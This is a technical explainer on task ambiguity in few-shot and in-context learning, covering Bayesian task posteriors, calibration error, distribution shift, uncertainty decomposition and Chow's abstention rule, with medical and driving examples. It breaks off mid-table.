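# Uncertainty about which task a few-shot learner faces, and why calibration matters in medicine and driving

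## What it means to be unsure which task one faces

In few-shot learning, a model must learn a new task from a handful of labelled examples, where ordinary training would use thousands. A hospital may want a classifier for a skin condition of which it has ten photographs. A chatbot user may paste in three customer complaints, each filed under a heading, and ask the model to file a fourth. Nobody states the rule in either case, so the model has to infer it, and a handful of examples often fits several rules equally well. Whichever rule the model follows, its answers can look faultless until it meets a case where the rules give different answers.

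### Tasks, context sets and queries

A *task* is the rule linking inputs to correct outputs that the user wants the model to follow, such as "label the lesion malignant or benign". The *context set* is the few labelled examples given to the model for a new task, and a *query* is a new input from the same task for the model to answer. In *Meta-learning Amidst Heterogeneity and Ambiguity*, Go and Yun (2021) also use the term "context set" and put the queries in a "target set", while researchers working on language models mostly call the labelled examples "demonstrations". Researchers usually describe the size of a problem as "N-way K-shot", meaning N classes with K examples of each, so a 2-way 5-shot lesion problem has ten labelled photographs.

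Learning a rule from ten photographs requires prior experience. A few-shot learner gets that experience from other tasks. The *task distribution* is the range of those tasks and how often each one occurs.

### Two ways of learning from few examples

Meta-learning means training on many tasks so that a new one takes only a few examples. The best-known recipe is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes as a pair of nested loops. Training maintains one set of starting weights, θ. For each training task the inner loop takes one or a few small steps that reduce the error on the context set, which gives weights fitted to that task:

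φ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here L is the error on the context set, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. The procedure then measures the error of φ on further examples from the same task. The outer loop adjusts θ to reduce this second error, summed over many tasks. When a new task arrives, only the inner loop runs. Other meta-learners adapt without gradient steps. In the neural processes that Go and Yun build on, one network condenses the context set into a summary and another combines the summary with each query.

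In-context learning means that a large language model learns from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with the view that this is implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training over a broad range of tasks is the outer loop and the inner loop happens while the model processes the prompt. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) formalizes this view. In its set-up, one of several task types generates a prompt made up of input–output pairs followed by one more input, and the model has to answer without knowing which type it was. In-context learning and explicit meta-learning work quite differently, but in both the model has to infer which task it faces.

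### Task ambiguity, and two things it is not

A few-shot learner faces *task ambiguity* when more than one task fits its context set. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A classifier trains on red squares and blue circles, and must then classify a blue square. The blue square belongs with the squares if the task is to sort by shape, but with the circles if the task is to sort by colour. The ambiguity does no harm when the classifier sees another red square, because both tasks give the same answer.

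Go and Yun define task ambiguity as having too few data points to infer which task is in force. That is the usual cause, but ambiguity also depends on which examples the learner sees. A thousand more red squares and blue circles would not reduce the ambiguity, while a single labelled blue square would resolve it. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that extending a prompt reduces task ambiguity on average, but not that every added example does.

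Ambiguous examples can drastically affect a language model's answers. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), a model received pairs of numbers with one number picked out of each: 2 from [2, 5], then 4 from [4, 3]. Both "take the first number" and "take the even number" fit these examples. Scored on whether it took the even number in new lists, the model got 0%. When the second example was [3, 4] instead, so that only the even-number rule fitted, it got 94%. The model scored 0% because it had settled on taking the first number, which the scoring counted as an error even though the examples fully supported it.

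A few examples can easily leave the task ambiguous by chance. Waterbirds, a dataset that Tamkin and colleagues use in the active-learning paper, consists of pictures of landbirds and waterbirds edited onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so in ten pictures drawn at random, every bird will match its background about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Such a context set fits "name the type of bird" and "name the type of background" equally well. A model that learned to name the background would score 95% on new pictures from the same source, but only 50% on the test pictures, where half the backgrounds match.

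Being unsure of the task is different from having a clear task with an ambiguous input. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the second problem with the sentence "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The task is clearly to find out whom "her" refers to, but the sentence does not contain the answer, and no number of worked examples would supply it.

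Label noise is a separate source of uncertainty. Suppose that one of the ten lesion photographs shows a benign mole, but a clinician has recorded it as malignant. The task and the picture are both clear, but the label is wrong. In practice, label noise and task ambiguity are hard to tell apart, because a wrong label can make the right task seem to fit the examples poorly and a wrong task seem to fit them better. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) reports that random label errors in the context set lowered accuracy and raised both kinds of measured uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce and the kind that would remain if the task were known.

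### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians had a framework for this problem, the hierarchical Bayesian model, long before the problem had its present name. From bottom to top, the model's levels are the data, the tasks that generate the data, and a prior, which specifies what tasks there are and how common each one is. Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, which first appeared in 1996, treated the prior as a fact about the learner's surroundings that the learner can discover by meeting many tasks. In his face recognition example, a network large enough to learn to recognise Jon could equally well learn to detect Mary, or smiling. If the learner knows which face-related tasks exist, one picture of Jon is enough to rule out Mary and everybody else, and a few more of him smiling, frowning, bearded and clean-shaven rule out the smile detector. Baxter expected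 a learner without that knowledge to need thousands of examples.

He also worked out how much extra information a learner needs when it has to learn the prior. When it learns n tasks together, the information it needs for each one approaches a + b(log n)/n, where a is the amount it would need if it already knew the prior. The second term is the extra information, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and b depends on how many dimensions the set of possible priors has. All this assumes that the true prior is among those the learner considers.

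*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) studied people in the same position. Eight subjects saw numbers that satisfied a hidden rule and rated how likely each of 30 other numbers was to satisfy it too. After seeing only the number 16, they spread their ratings widely. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 0 or near 1 according to whether it was a power of two, although "even numbers" fits those four just as well. They had a good reason to prefer powers of two, because four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two. A Bayesian model that averaged over all the candidate rules, weighting each by its probability, matched the ratings on this task much more closely (R² = 0.91) than one that committed to the most specific rule (R² = 0.47).

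Averaging over rules is easy with a few thousand rules about numbers. It is very hard with neural networks, where each candidate is a setting of thousands or millions of weights, and the few-shot methods that scaled up in the 2010s mostly produced one answer per context set instead. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) showed that MAML approximates inference in a hierarchical Bayesian model but keeps only a single best guess at the weights for each task. They warned that the approximation may be inaccurate when the probability is not concentrated around that guess, as happens when the task is ambiguous.

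Finn, Xu and Levine (2018) then focused on this difficulty, which they called task ambiguity, in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*. They argued that even the best possible prior cannot supply information that the examples lack, so a few-shot learner should be able to propose several solutions, whose disagreement would show how far to trust any of them. They gave few-shot medical image classification as a case where this matters for safety, but they did not test it. Their experiments used curves, circles and photographs of celebrities.

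Three years later, Wang, Grigsby and colleagues (2021) still complained in *ST-MAML* that recent work on MAML-type methods had paid the problem little attention, even though it gets worse when tasks come from several distinct distributions and a context set has more possible origins. Language models made the problem common, because anyone who writes a prompt is specifying a task, often in a hurry. Tamkin and colleagues therefore extended the idea from examples to instructions in their paper on language models. "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, so a label attached to that sentence could refer to either. The benchmark they built on such sentences contrasts two candidate tasks at a time, though they acknowledge that a real request may have any number of possible interpretations.

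### Calibration

A model that cannot tell which task it faces could at least report low confidence. Whether we can trust the confidence it reports depends on its *calibration*, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the queries it answers with 80% confidence.

The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its size. Suppose a model has labelled ten lesions:

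| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 55% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.17. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

The ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. Average confidence over the ten lesions is 79% and accuracy is 80%, so putting all ten into a single group would give an ECE of 0.01, because overconfidence in the most confident predictions and underconfidence in the least confident ones cancel out. The ECE can also improve when accuracy gets worse. If the model had got one of its two least confident answers wrong, the ECE would have dropped from 0.17 to 0.09. Ten predictions are far too few for a reliable estimate.

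Classifiers are not guaranteed to be calibrated, as Tamkin and colleagues point out in the active-learning paper, though they cite evidence that pretraining on large datasets improves calibration. Suppose the task could be sorting by shape or by colour, and a model has settled on shape with 99% confidence throughout. Tested on red squares and blue circles, it is right every time and its ECE is 0.01, but this figure doesn't measure how it handles blue squares, because the test contains none. Suppose a second model sorts blue squares by shape with 50% confidence. If half its users want shape and half want colour, it is calibrated across all of them together, but it gets every blue square wrong for the users who want colour.

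### Three kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For a few-shot learner, the difference can be in the inputs, in how often each task occurs, or in the tasks themselves.

A shift in the inputs doesn't change the rule for labeling them. Such a shift occurs when the lesion classifier moves to a clinic with a different camera, or when a system that identifies wild animals receives pictures from a new site. A model that relied on the lighting or the background will now make mistakes, even though the correct labels are the same.

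A shift in how often each task occurs is harder to spot, because every input and every task may be familiar. Suppose nine in ten requests in training asked for "malignant or benign" and one in ten for "refer to a specialist or not". Given a context set that fits both tasks, the model will rightly favour the malignancy task. If the proportions reverse after deployment, the model will still favour that task given the same context set, but it will now be wrong nine times in ten.

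The third possibility is a task never seen in training. Few-shot learners are trained on many tasks so that they can handle new ones from the same family. How well a learner does this depends on what it learned from the training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares trained models with two idealised predictors. One gives weight only to the particular tasks in the training data, so it can only blend those tasks when it meets a new one. The other gives weight to the whole distribution from which those tasks came. Neither predictor covers an *out-of-distribution task*, which is unlike anything in that distribution.

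This uncertainty arises in both medicine and driving. A clinic using a new scanner or diagnosing a rare disease has few labelled cases, because specialists must label each one and privacy limits sharing. A self-driving car must handle combinations of light, weather and road shape that its developers may have recorded only a few times. A wrong answer may lead to a missed tumour or a collision.

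## Theory: how examples identify a task, and what a shift does to the answer

When two tasks fit its context set, a learner can pick one, or it can give each a weight and base its answers on both. Probability theory determines the correct weights if the learner knows which tasks exist and how common each one is. Most of the difficulty arises when the learner lacks this knowledge.

### The posterior over tasks

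Let t stand for a task, p(t) for its frequency in the task distribution, and D for a context set of n examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). A task assigns a probability p(y | x, t) to each label y that an input x could have. A task without label noise assigns 1 to a single label, and a task with 10% noise assigns it 0.9. The *likelihood* of a task is the probability it gives to all the labels in the context set together. If label errors are independent, that is the product of the n separate probabilities. Bayes' theorem multiplies the likelihood by the task's frequency to give the *posterior over tasks*:

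p(t | D) = p(t) · p(y₁ | x₁, t) · … · p(yₙ | xₙ, t) / p(D)

The divisor p(D) is the sum of the numerator over all tasks, which makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

With only two tasks, it is easier to follow the odds between them. Each example multiplies the odds by the ratio of its label's probabilities under the two tasks. If the label has probability 0.9 under one task and 0.1 under the other, the odds change by a factor of nine. If the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change, so more red squares and blue circles never help a learner decide between shape and colour.

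To answer a query x, the learner takes each task's prediction and averages them, using the posterior as weights:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, t) · p(t | D), summed over all tasks t

Statisticians call this averaged prediction the posterior predictive distribution. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, points out that the formula needs a prior in which the inputs and the labelling rule are independent. If they are dependent, the query also provides evidence about the task. For example, if a hospital's close-up photographs mostly come with requests for a malignancy label, a close-up query should raise the weight of the malignancy task before anyone has labelled it.

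### Why training on many tasks leads to the average

Few learners calculate this sum, because the list of tasks is usually far too long, but ordinary training can still bring them close to it. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed a procedure that shows why. A program draws a task from a prior, generates a small dataset from it, and hides one label. A network receives the rest of the dataset and assigns probabilities to the hidden label. Its penalty is the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. The program repeats this with a newly drawn task each time.

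The hidden label can differ between training rounds that have the same context set and query, because different tasks could have generated the same examples. Suppose the label is "malignant" in 70% of these rounds. A network that assigns "malignant" a probability q has an average loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 1.39 if q is 0.99, 0.69 if q is 0.5, and 0.61 if q is 0.7, which is the lowest possible value. The network minimizes its loss by outputting the label's frequency, which is the averaged prediction.

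The general result has the same form. If p is the averaged prediction and q is the network's output, then

average log loss = average of H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of p, a measure of uncertainty that does not depend on the network. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and equals zero only when they are identical. Reducing the loss therefore moves q towards p. The network does not have to list the tasks or compute a posterior.

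Müller and colleagues prove that the network with the lowest possible loss gives exactly the averaged prediction, provided the network is flexible enough to express it. Nagler notes that real networks normally are not, and that training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Because the loss is an average over training queries, errors on a rare kind of query raise it only slightly. If two candidate tasks disagree on 2% of training queries, and the network gives a probability of 0.99 on those queries when it should give 0.7, its average loss rises by only 0.016. If the tasks disagreed on 40% of training queries, the same mistake would raise the loss by 0.31. So when the queries that separate the tasks are rare in the training data, training pushes the network only weakly towards the right confidence on them.

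A network that reaches the averaged prediction is calibrated, but only over cases pooled from all the tasks in the training distribution, in their training proportions. Within a single task, predictions made with 70% confidence can have any accuracy.

### Two tasks and a shift

Suppose that tasks A and B both fit a context set, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that neither has label noise. At first they disagree on 2% of inputs. A model that always predicts A's label is wrong when B is the true task and the two tasks disagree, so its expected error rate is 0.3 × 2% = 0.6%. If the inputs then shift so that the tasks disagree on 40% of them, the expected error rate rises to 12%, although the model and the tasks have not changed.

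The averaged prediction gives A's label a probability of 0.7 on exactly the disputed inputs, and 1 everywhere else.

| | Tasks disagree on 2% of inputs | Tasks disagree on 40% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error rate, either model | 0.6% | 12% |
| Average confidence, model committed to A | 100% | 100% |
| Average confidence, averaged prediction | 99.4% | 88% |

When forced to choose, both models give A's label on every disputed input, so averaging prevents no errors here. However, the averaged prediction shows which answers could be wrong, which lets a system treat them differently, for example by passing them to a person.

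The 12% error rate is an average over two cases. The model makes no errors if the task is A and gets 40% of queries wrong if it is B. Suppose a clinic where the task is B audits the averaged prediction on its own patients. It will find 70% confidence in a wrong answer for 40% of them, and may reasonably conclude that the model is badly calibrated. But the model's confidence is right across all the clinics that might have supplied the same context set, because the task is A in 70% of them.

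A change in how often each task occurs does more damage. Suppose A and B were equally common in training, so that the odds of 7 to 3 come entirely from the examples. If B becomes four times as common as A, the correct odds are 7 to 12, and A's probability is 37%. The averaged prediction is still 70%, which is now wrong even on average over all clinics. Anyone who knows the new frequencies can correct the posterior by multiplying each task's weight by its new frequency, dividing by the old one, and rescaling, but a single context set gives hardly any sign that a correction is needed.

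### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A learner can also be 70% confident when it knows the task exactly. If 30% of labels are random errors, no learner could justify more confidence than that. More examples would not help, whereas a single example can be enough to distinguish A from B. Because the two situations call for different responses, researchers try to measure them separately. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is what would remain if the learner knew the task exactly, and *epistemic uncertainty* is what more data would reduce.

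The usual measures start from entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A certain answer has an entropy of 0, and an even choice between two labels has an entropy of 1. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H[p(y | x, D)] = Σ p(t | D) · H[p(y | x, t)] + I(y; t | x, D)

The first part is the expected entropy given the task. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits the approach to Depeweg and colleagues, explains that this can represent aleatoric uncertainty because fixing a hypothesis removes the epistemic uncertainty. The learner does not know which hypothesis to fix, so it averages over them. The second part is the *mutual information* between the answer and the task, which represents epistemic uncertainty. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) interpret it in two equivalent ways,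 as how much the correct label would be expected to reveal about the task and as the average disagreement between the individual tasks' predictions and the averaged one.

Four cases with two possible labels show how the split works:

| Case | Probability of the likelier label | Total entropy | Expected entropy given the task | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, no noise, disputed input | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
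| One known task, 30% label noise | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, 10% noise, disputed input | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, 10% noise, undisputed input | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the last case the learner is still just as unsure of its task, but the mutual information is zero because that uncertainty doesn't affect its prediction for this query. A model that commits to one task has zero mutual information on every query, even when its context set is ambiguous.

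*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes entropy as arguably the most common basis for uncertainty measures in machine learning. It also acknowledges criticism from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They argue that neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part coherently measures what it is supposed to, and they question whether the two should add up to a total. They report that experiments on several computer vision tasks support the criticism.

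Suppose, for example, that a learner gives equal weight to a task whose labels follow a strict rule and a task whose labels are coin flips. The expected entropy is 0.5 bits, but the true aleatoric uncertainty is either 0 or 1 bit. A few more examples will move the estimate towards one of these values, although aleatoric uncertainty is meant to be the part that examples cannot change. According to Jayasekera and colleagues, the expected entropy approaches the true value if the model contains the correct task and the posterior concentrates on it as data accumulate. When the context set is ambiguous, a few-shot learner's posterior has not yet concentrated on one task.

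A different problem with mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty is that it can be lower for a learner that knows less. Suppose a learner knows nothing about how often a certain kind of lesion is malignant, and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Its total uncertainty about the next lesion is 1 bit, of which only 0.28 bits is mutual information. A second learner has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely rules, which give the next lesion opposite labels with certainty. Its total is also 1 bit, but all of it is mutual information. With two labels the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so a larger aleatoric part leaves less room for the epistemic part.

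One reasonable reply is that the equation is an identity, so the dispute is over what to call its terms. Another is that the figures make sense if mutual information means what one more label would reveal. One label is enough to decide between two strict rules, but it gives little information about an unknown rate. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) avoid much of the difficulty by following the statistician Bruno de Finetti and locating epistemic uncertainty in a long sequence of future observations. For the learner with the unknown malignancy rate, the share of malignant cases in a long sequence could be anything from none to all, so this approach captures all of the learner's ignorance. For numerical answers, variance splits as entropy does, into the average variance within tasks plus the variance between the tasks' mean predictions.

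When the task is ambiguous, the objections are less serious for mutual information than for expected entropy. If the candidate tasks are fairly strict rules, mutual information identifies the queries on which they disagree. But treating a few-shot learner's expected entropy as noise that no further example could reduce would be risky.

### When the true task is missing from the prior

Both measures depend on which tasks the learner considers possible. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the learner's prior contains only tasks A and B, with equal probability. The learner assumes 10% label noise, but the labels actually have none. The true rule is neither A nor B, but it agrees with A on 70% of inputs and with B on 60%.

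Twenty typical examples will match A 14 times and B 12 times. Each match multiplies a task's likelihood by 0.9, and each mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. A has two more matches and two fewer mismatches than B, so the odds in its favour are (0.9/0.1)² = 81 to 1, and its posterior probability is 99%. The averaged prediction then gives A's label a probability of 0.89 where A and B disagree and 0.90 where they agree, but that label is correct 70% of the time.

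The usual warning signs are absent, since the posterior is concentrated on one task and the mutual information is at most 0.03 bits on any query. More data of the same kind make the problem worse, because forty typical examples raise the odds to 6,561 to 1 while the accuracy remains at 70%. The learner measures only its uncertainty about whether the task is A or B, and the evidence on that question is strong.

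Nagler proves a general version of this result. As the context set grows, the averaged prediction converges to the candidate closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, whether or not the truth is among the candidates. The proof requires a unique closest candidate at a finite distance, and a prior that does not spread its probability too thinly over a very rich set of rules. He takes the theorem to mean that if the prior is broad enough, its closest candidate will be close to the truth, and a learner can do well without having the exact task among its candidates. But with a prior of two tasks, the closest candidate is wrong on 30% of inputs.

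The condition that the closest candidate be unique also matters. Suppose tasks A and B each agree with the true rule on 65% of inputs and disagree with each other on half. They are equally close to the true rule, but after a hundred examples, one of them can easily be seven matches ahead by chance, which gives odds of 9⁷, or nearly five million, to 1 in its favor. A second context set from the same source could give similar odds for the other task.

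### What the likelihood of the context set can reveal

The posterior gives only the probability of each task relative to the others, because dividing by p(D) discards the information about whether any of them fits well. That information remains in p(D), the probability of the context set under the whole prior, which statisticians call the *marginal likelihood*.

In the example above, if A were the task, the expected number of matches in twenty would be 18. The learner got 14. With 10% noise, 14 matches or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time. The negative log marginal likelihood, −ln p(D), is 16.0 for this context set, compared with an average of about 7.2 for context sets from tasks on the list. The learner can therefore assign 99% probability to A over its other task even when there is good reason to doubt that either is right.

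Such a check needs enough examples to work with. Suppose the learner raises an alarm when too few examples match A, and sets the limit so that about 1% of context sets that do come from A cause a false alarm:

| Examples | Alarm if matches are at or below | False alarms when A is the task | Alarms when the true rule agrees with A on 70% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 20 | 14 | 1.1% | 58% |
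| 50 | 39 | 0.9% | 92% |

With five examples, the check misses most context sets from the unlisted rule. It also cannot identify the cause of a poor fit, because task A with 30% label noise would produce the same numbers of matches as the unlisted rule. Nor can it detect a rule that differs from A only on inputs missing from the context set. For example, if the true rule is "A, except on photographs taken under ultraviolet light", a set of ordinary photographs will fit A perfectly, so the check will not flag it.

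Park, Almecija and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, build this check into LUMA, a meta-learning method for numerical answers. LUMA represents the task distribution as a Gaussian process, in which the labels y of any K inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The score for a context set is then

−ln p(D) = ½ [ (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) + ln det Σ + K ln 2π ]

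The first term grows as the labels move further from the values expected from the training tasks, relative to the expected spread. A high score suggests an out-of-distribution task. When the training tasks fall into clusters, such as straight lines and sine waves, LUMA uses a mixture of several Gaussian processes. A single Gaussian process would have to cover both clusters, and might then give a fairly low score to functions that resemble neither.

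A model that predicts sequences can calculate the marginal likelihood without a list of tasks. It predicts each label given the earlier examples, and the product of the probabilities it assigns to the observed labels is p(D). Ye and Namkoong observe that pretraining maximizes this quantity over the training sequences. A low value for a new context set means that the model repeatedly assigned low probability to the labels that came next.

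### Networks trained on synthetic priors

Müller and colleagues call their networks *prior-data fitted networks*, or PFNs. They write the prior as a program that generates tasks, so the program specifies exactly which tasks the network is trained for. In one experiment, the tasks came from a Gaussian process simple enough that the exact averaged prediction was known. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved as the network trained on more datasets.

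*Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with an exact Bayesian calculation on a problem with a small set of possible priors. The transformer's estimates again came very close to the exact ones. Both comparisons used new datasets from the network's training distribution, so they support the argument from log loss but do not test what happens after a shift.

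A shift in only the size of the context set is easy to overlook. Nagler examined TabPFN, a PFN for small tables of data. It was trained on datasets of up to 1,023 examples, but its predictions still improve on larger datasets. He argues that the Bayesian theory cannot explain this, because there is no reason to expect a network to behave like a Bayesian learner at sizes it was not trained on. His explanation splits the error into *variance*, how much the prediction changes from one context set to another from the same task, and *bias*, the gap between the average prediction and the truth.

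A transformer combines examples through attention, which takes a weighted average of them. As the context set grows, each example has less influence, so the variance of the prediction shrinks whatever the network has learned. Nagler proves this for a network with one layer. Nothing similar removes the bias. For the bias to disappear over a wide range of tasks, the prediction would eventually have to depend only on examples close to the query, but attention always gives distant examples some influence. In his simulation with 500 datasets, TabPFN's variance fell in proportion to 1/n, while its bias fell until there were about 1,000 examples and then levelled off. When he gave the network only the examples nearest to each query, the bias kept falling, but the variance was slightly higher.

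The result implies that agreement across context sets does not show that a model's confidence is justified. A network that gives the same answer for many different large context sets may have low variance and a persistent bias, which would make it consistently wrong. Its agreement resembles the near-certainty of the learner that had to choose between A and B.

*Universal priors* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about unfamiliar sizes. It concludes that, under a particular assumption about how the transformer extends to longer inputs, the network still performs a kind of Bayesian inference, with an *α-posterior*. Its experiments fit that conclusion well. An α-posterior raises the likelihood to a power α before applying Bayes' theorem. If α is below 1, every example counts for less than it should under the model's assumptions. With α at one half, the odds of 81 to 1 in the earlier example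 would be only 9 to 1. That degree of certainty would be more sensible, although A would still be the wrong rule.

### In-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked why a language model would infer a task from a prompt, when nobody programmed its prior and its training documents are not sets of labelled examples. They started from the observation that a document tends to keep to one subject and format. Biographies, for instance, often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word, the model has to infer which pattern the document follows. Given a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", it can use the same ability to infer that the task is to give the nationality.

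They turned the idea into a theorem about a simplified setting. A hidden *concept*, which corresponds to a task, generates each training document through a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The prompt is a string of independent examples that share one concept, separated by a delimiter such as a new line. It looks unlike the training data, since biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and these unusual transitions act as misleading evidence about the concept.

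The proof compares each rival concept with the true one by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the true concept's, averaged per example. If this average settles below zero, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. This happens when the tokens within an example provide more information in favour of the true concept than the odd transitions can remove. Longer examples help because they contain more informative tokens for each transition. If the condition holds for every rival, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples goes to infinity. If some rivals are too similar to the true concept to rule out, the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to example length, under some further conditions.

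The theorem assumes that the language model reproduces the distribution of its training documents exactly, that the prompt's concept underlies some of those documents, and that the delimiter is not much more likely under one concept than another. Two limits matter especially for calibration. The theorem concerns only which answer is most probable, so a model could satisfy it and still assign the wrong probabilities. It also assumes that the query comes from the same source as the examples. Rival concepts similar to the prompt's are harmless in the theorem because they give similar answers on that source. The rival task in the two-task example was also harmless until the share of disputed inputs rose from 2% to 40%.

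Xie and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. As predicted, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the prompts came from five concepts absent from the training data, in-context learning failed, even with many examples. The results also cast doubt on the assumption of an exact fit, because two models can predict documents almost equally well and still differ widely in how well they infer a task from a prompt. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer predicted held-out documents slightly better than an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text token by token, but it got 81% of the in-context answers right, compared with 96% for the LSTM.

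Another line of theory does not use hidden Markov models. A model is *exchangeable* if the probability it gives to a set of examples does not depend on their order. De Finetti's theorem shows that an exchangeable model of an unlimited sequence is equivalent to a prior over tasks combined with Bayesian updating, even if nobody specified the tasks. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use this equivalence in both directions. For independent examples from one source, a model that is not exchangeable cannot be a Bayesian learner of this kind.

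Falck and colleagues derive a requirement that can be tested using only a model's predictions, the *martingale property*. Suppose a model predicts the outcome for the next patient in a trial, then generates outcomes for some other patients, adds them to the prompt, and predicts again. Averaged over many such generated sets, the second prediction must equal the first, because the generated outcomes contain no new information. If the average moves, the model's own guesses have shifted its prediction, and its uncertainty no longer splits cleanly into a part that more patients would reduce and a part that they would not. Falck and colleagues reported violations in several language models of the time, including GPT-4. Xie and colleagues had already found a simpler problem in their small transformer, whose accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points with the order of the same four examples.

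## Theory: when to abstain, and what few examples can guarantee

A learner that gives one task a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 can either answer the query or *abstain* and pass the case to a person or a fallback. The better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with a referral, and on whether the learner's probabilities are right, which a handful of examples can rarely establish.

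### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 20 units, a referral costs 1, and a correct answer costs nothing. A learner that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 20(1 − p) if it answers. Answering is cheaper than referring only when this is less than 1, which means when p is above 0.95. If abstaining costs A and an error costs E, the rule is

abstain if p < 1 − A/E

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for abstaining and worked out how the error rate and abstention rate depend on each other. The rule extends to errors with different losses because its underlying principle, as stated in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a missed melanoma has a loss of 100, a false alarm 5 and a referral 1, the learner should answer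 "benign" when the probability of malignancy is below 1%, answer "malignant" when it is above 80%, and refer the cases in between.

Chow's rule does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the threshold matters. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Some wrong probabilities therefore do no harm. The learner that still reported 0.70 for A's label after the correct figure had fallen to 0.37 should abstain at either value.

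An error in a model's confidence increases the expected loss when it moves a case across the threshold between referring and answering. If a wrong answer has a loss of 20 and a referral has a loss of 1, a model that reports a confidence of 0.97 will answer, because that confidence implies an expected loss of only 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. If the model is right only 80% of the time, the actual expected loss is 20 × 0.2 = 4, so it should have referred the case.

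The model that commits to task A and the one that averages over A and B made the same errors when both had to answer every query, but they behave differently when they can abstain. With these costs, the committed model still answers every query, while the averaging model refers those on which the tasks disagree. If the tasks disagree on 2% of inputs, the committed model costs 0.12 per query and the averaging model 0.02. If the inputs shift so that the tasks disagree on 40%, the costs rise to 2.4 and 0.4. After the shift, the committed model is therefore worse than using no model and referring every query, which would cost 1 per query.

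### Calibration and ranking

A system could also refer its least confident 20% of cases, whatever confidence it reports for them. This requires only good *ranking*, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. AUC measures ranking, here as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

Good calibration and good ranking can each occur without the other. Suppose three models give identical answers to 100 queries. They get 49 right out of 50 easy queries and 31 out of 50 hard ones, which makes 80% overall. They differ only in the confidence they report, and all three follow Chow's rule with the threshold at 0.95:

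| Reported confidence | AUC | Queries answered | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|
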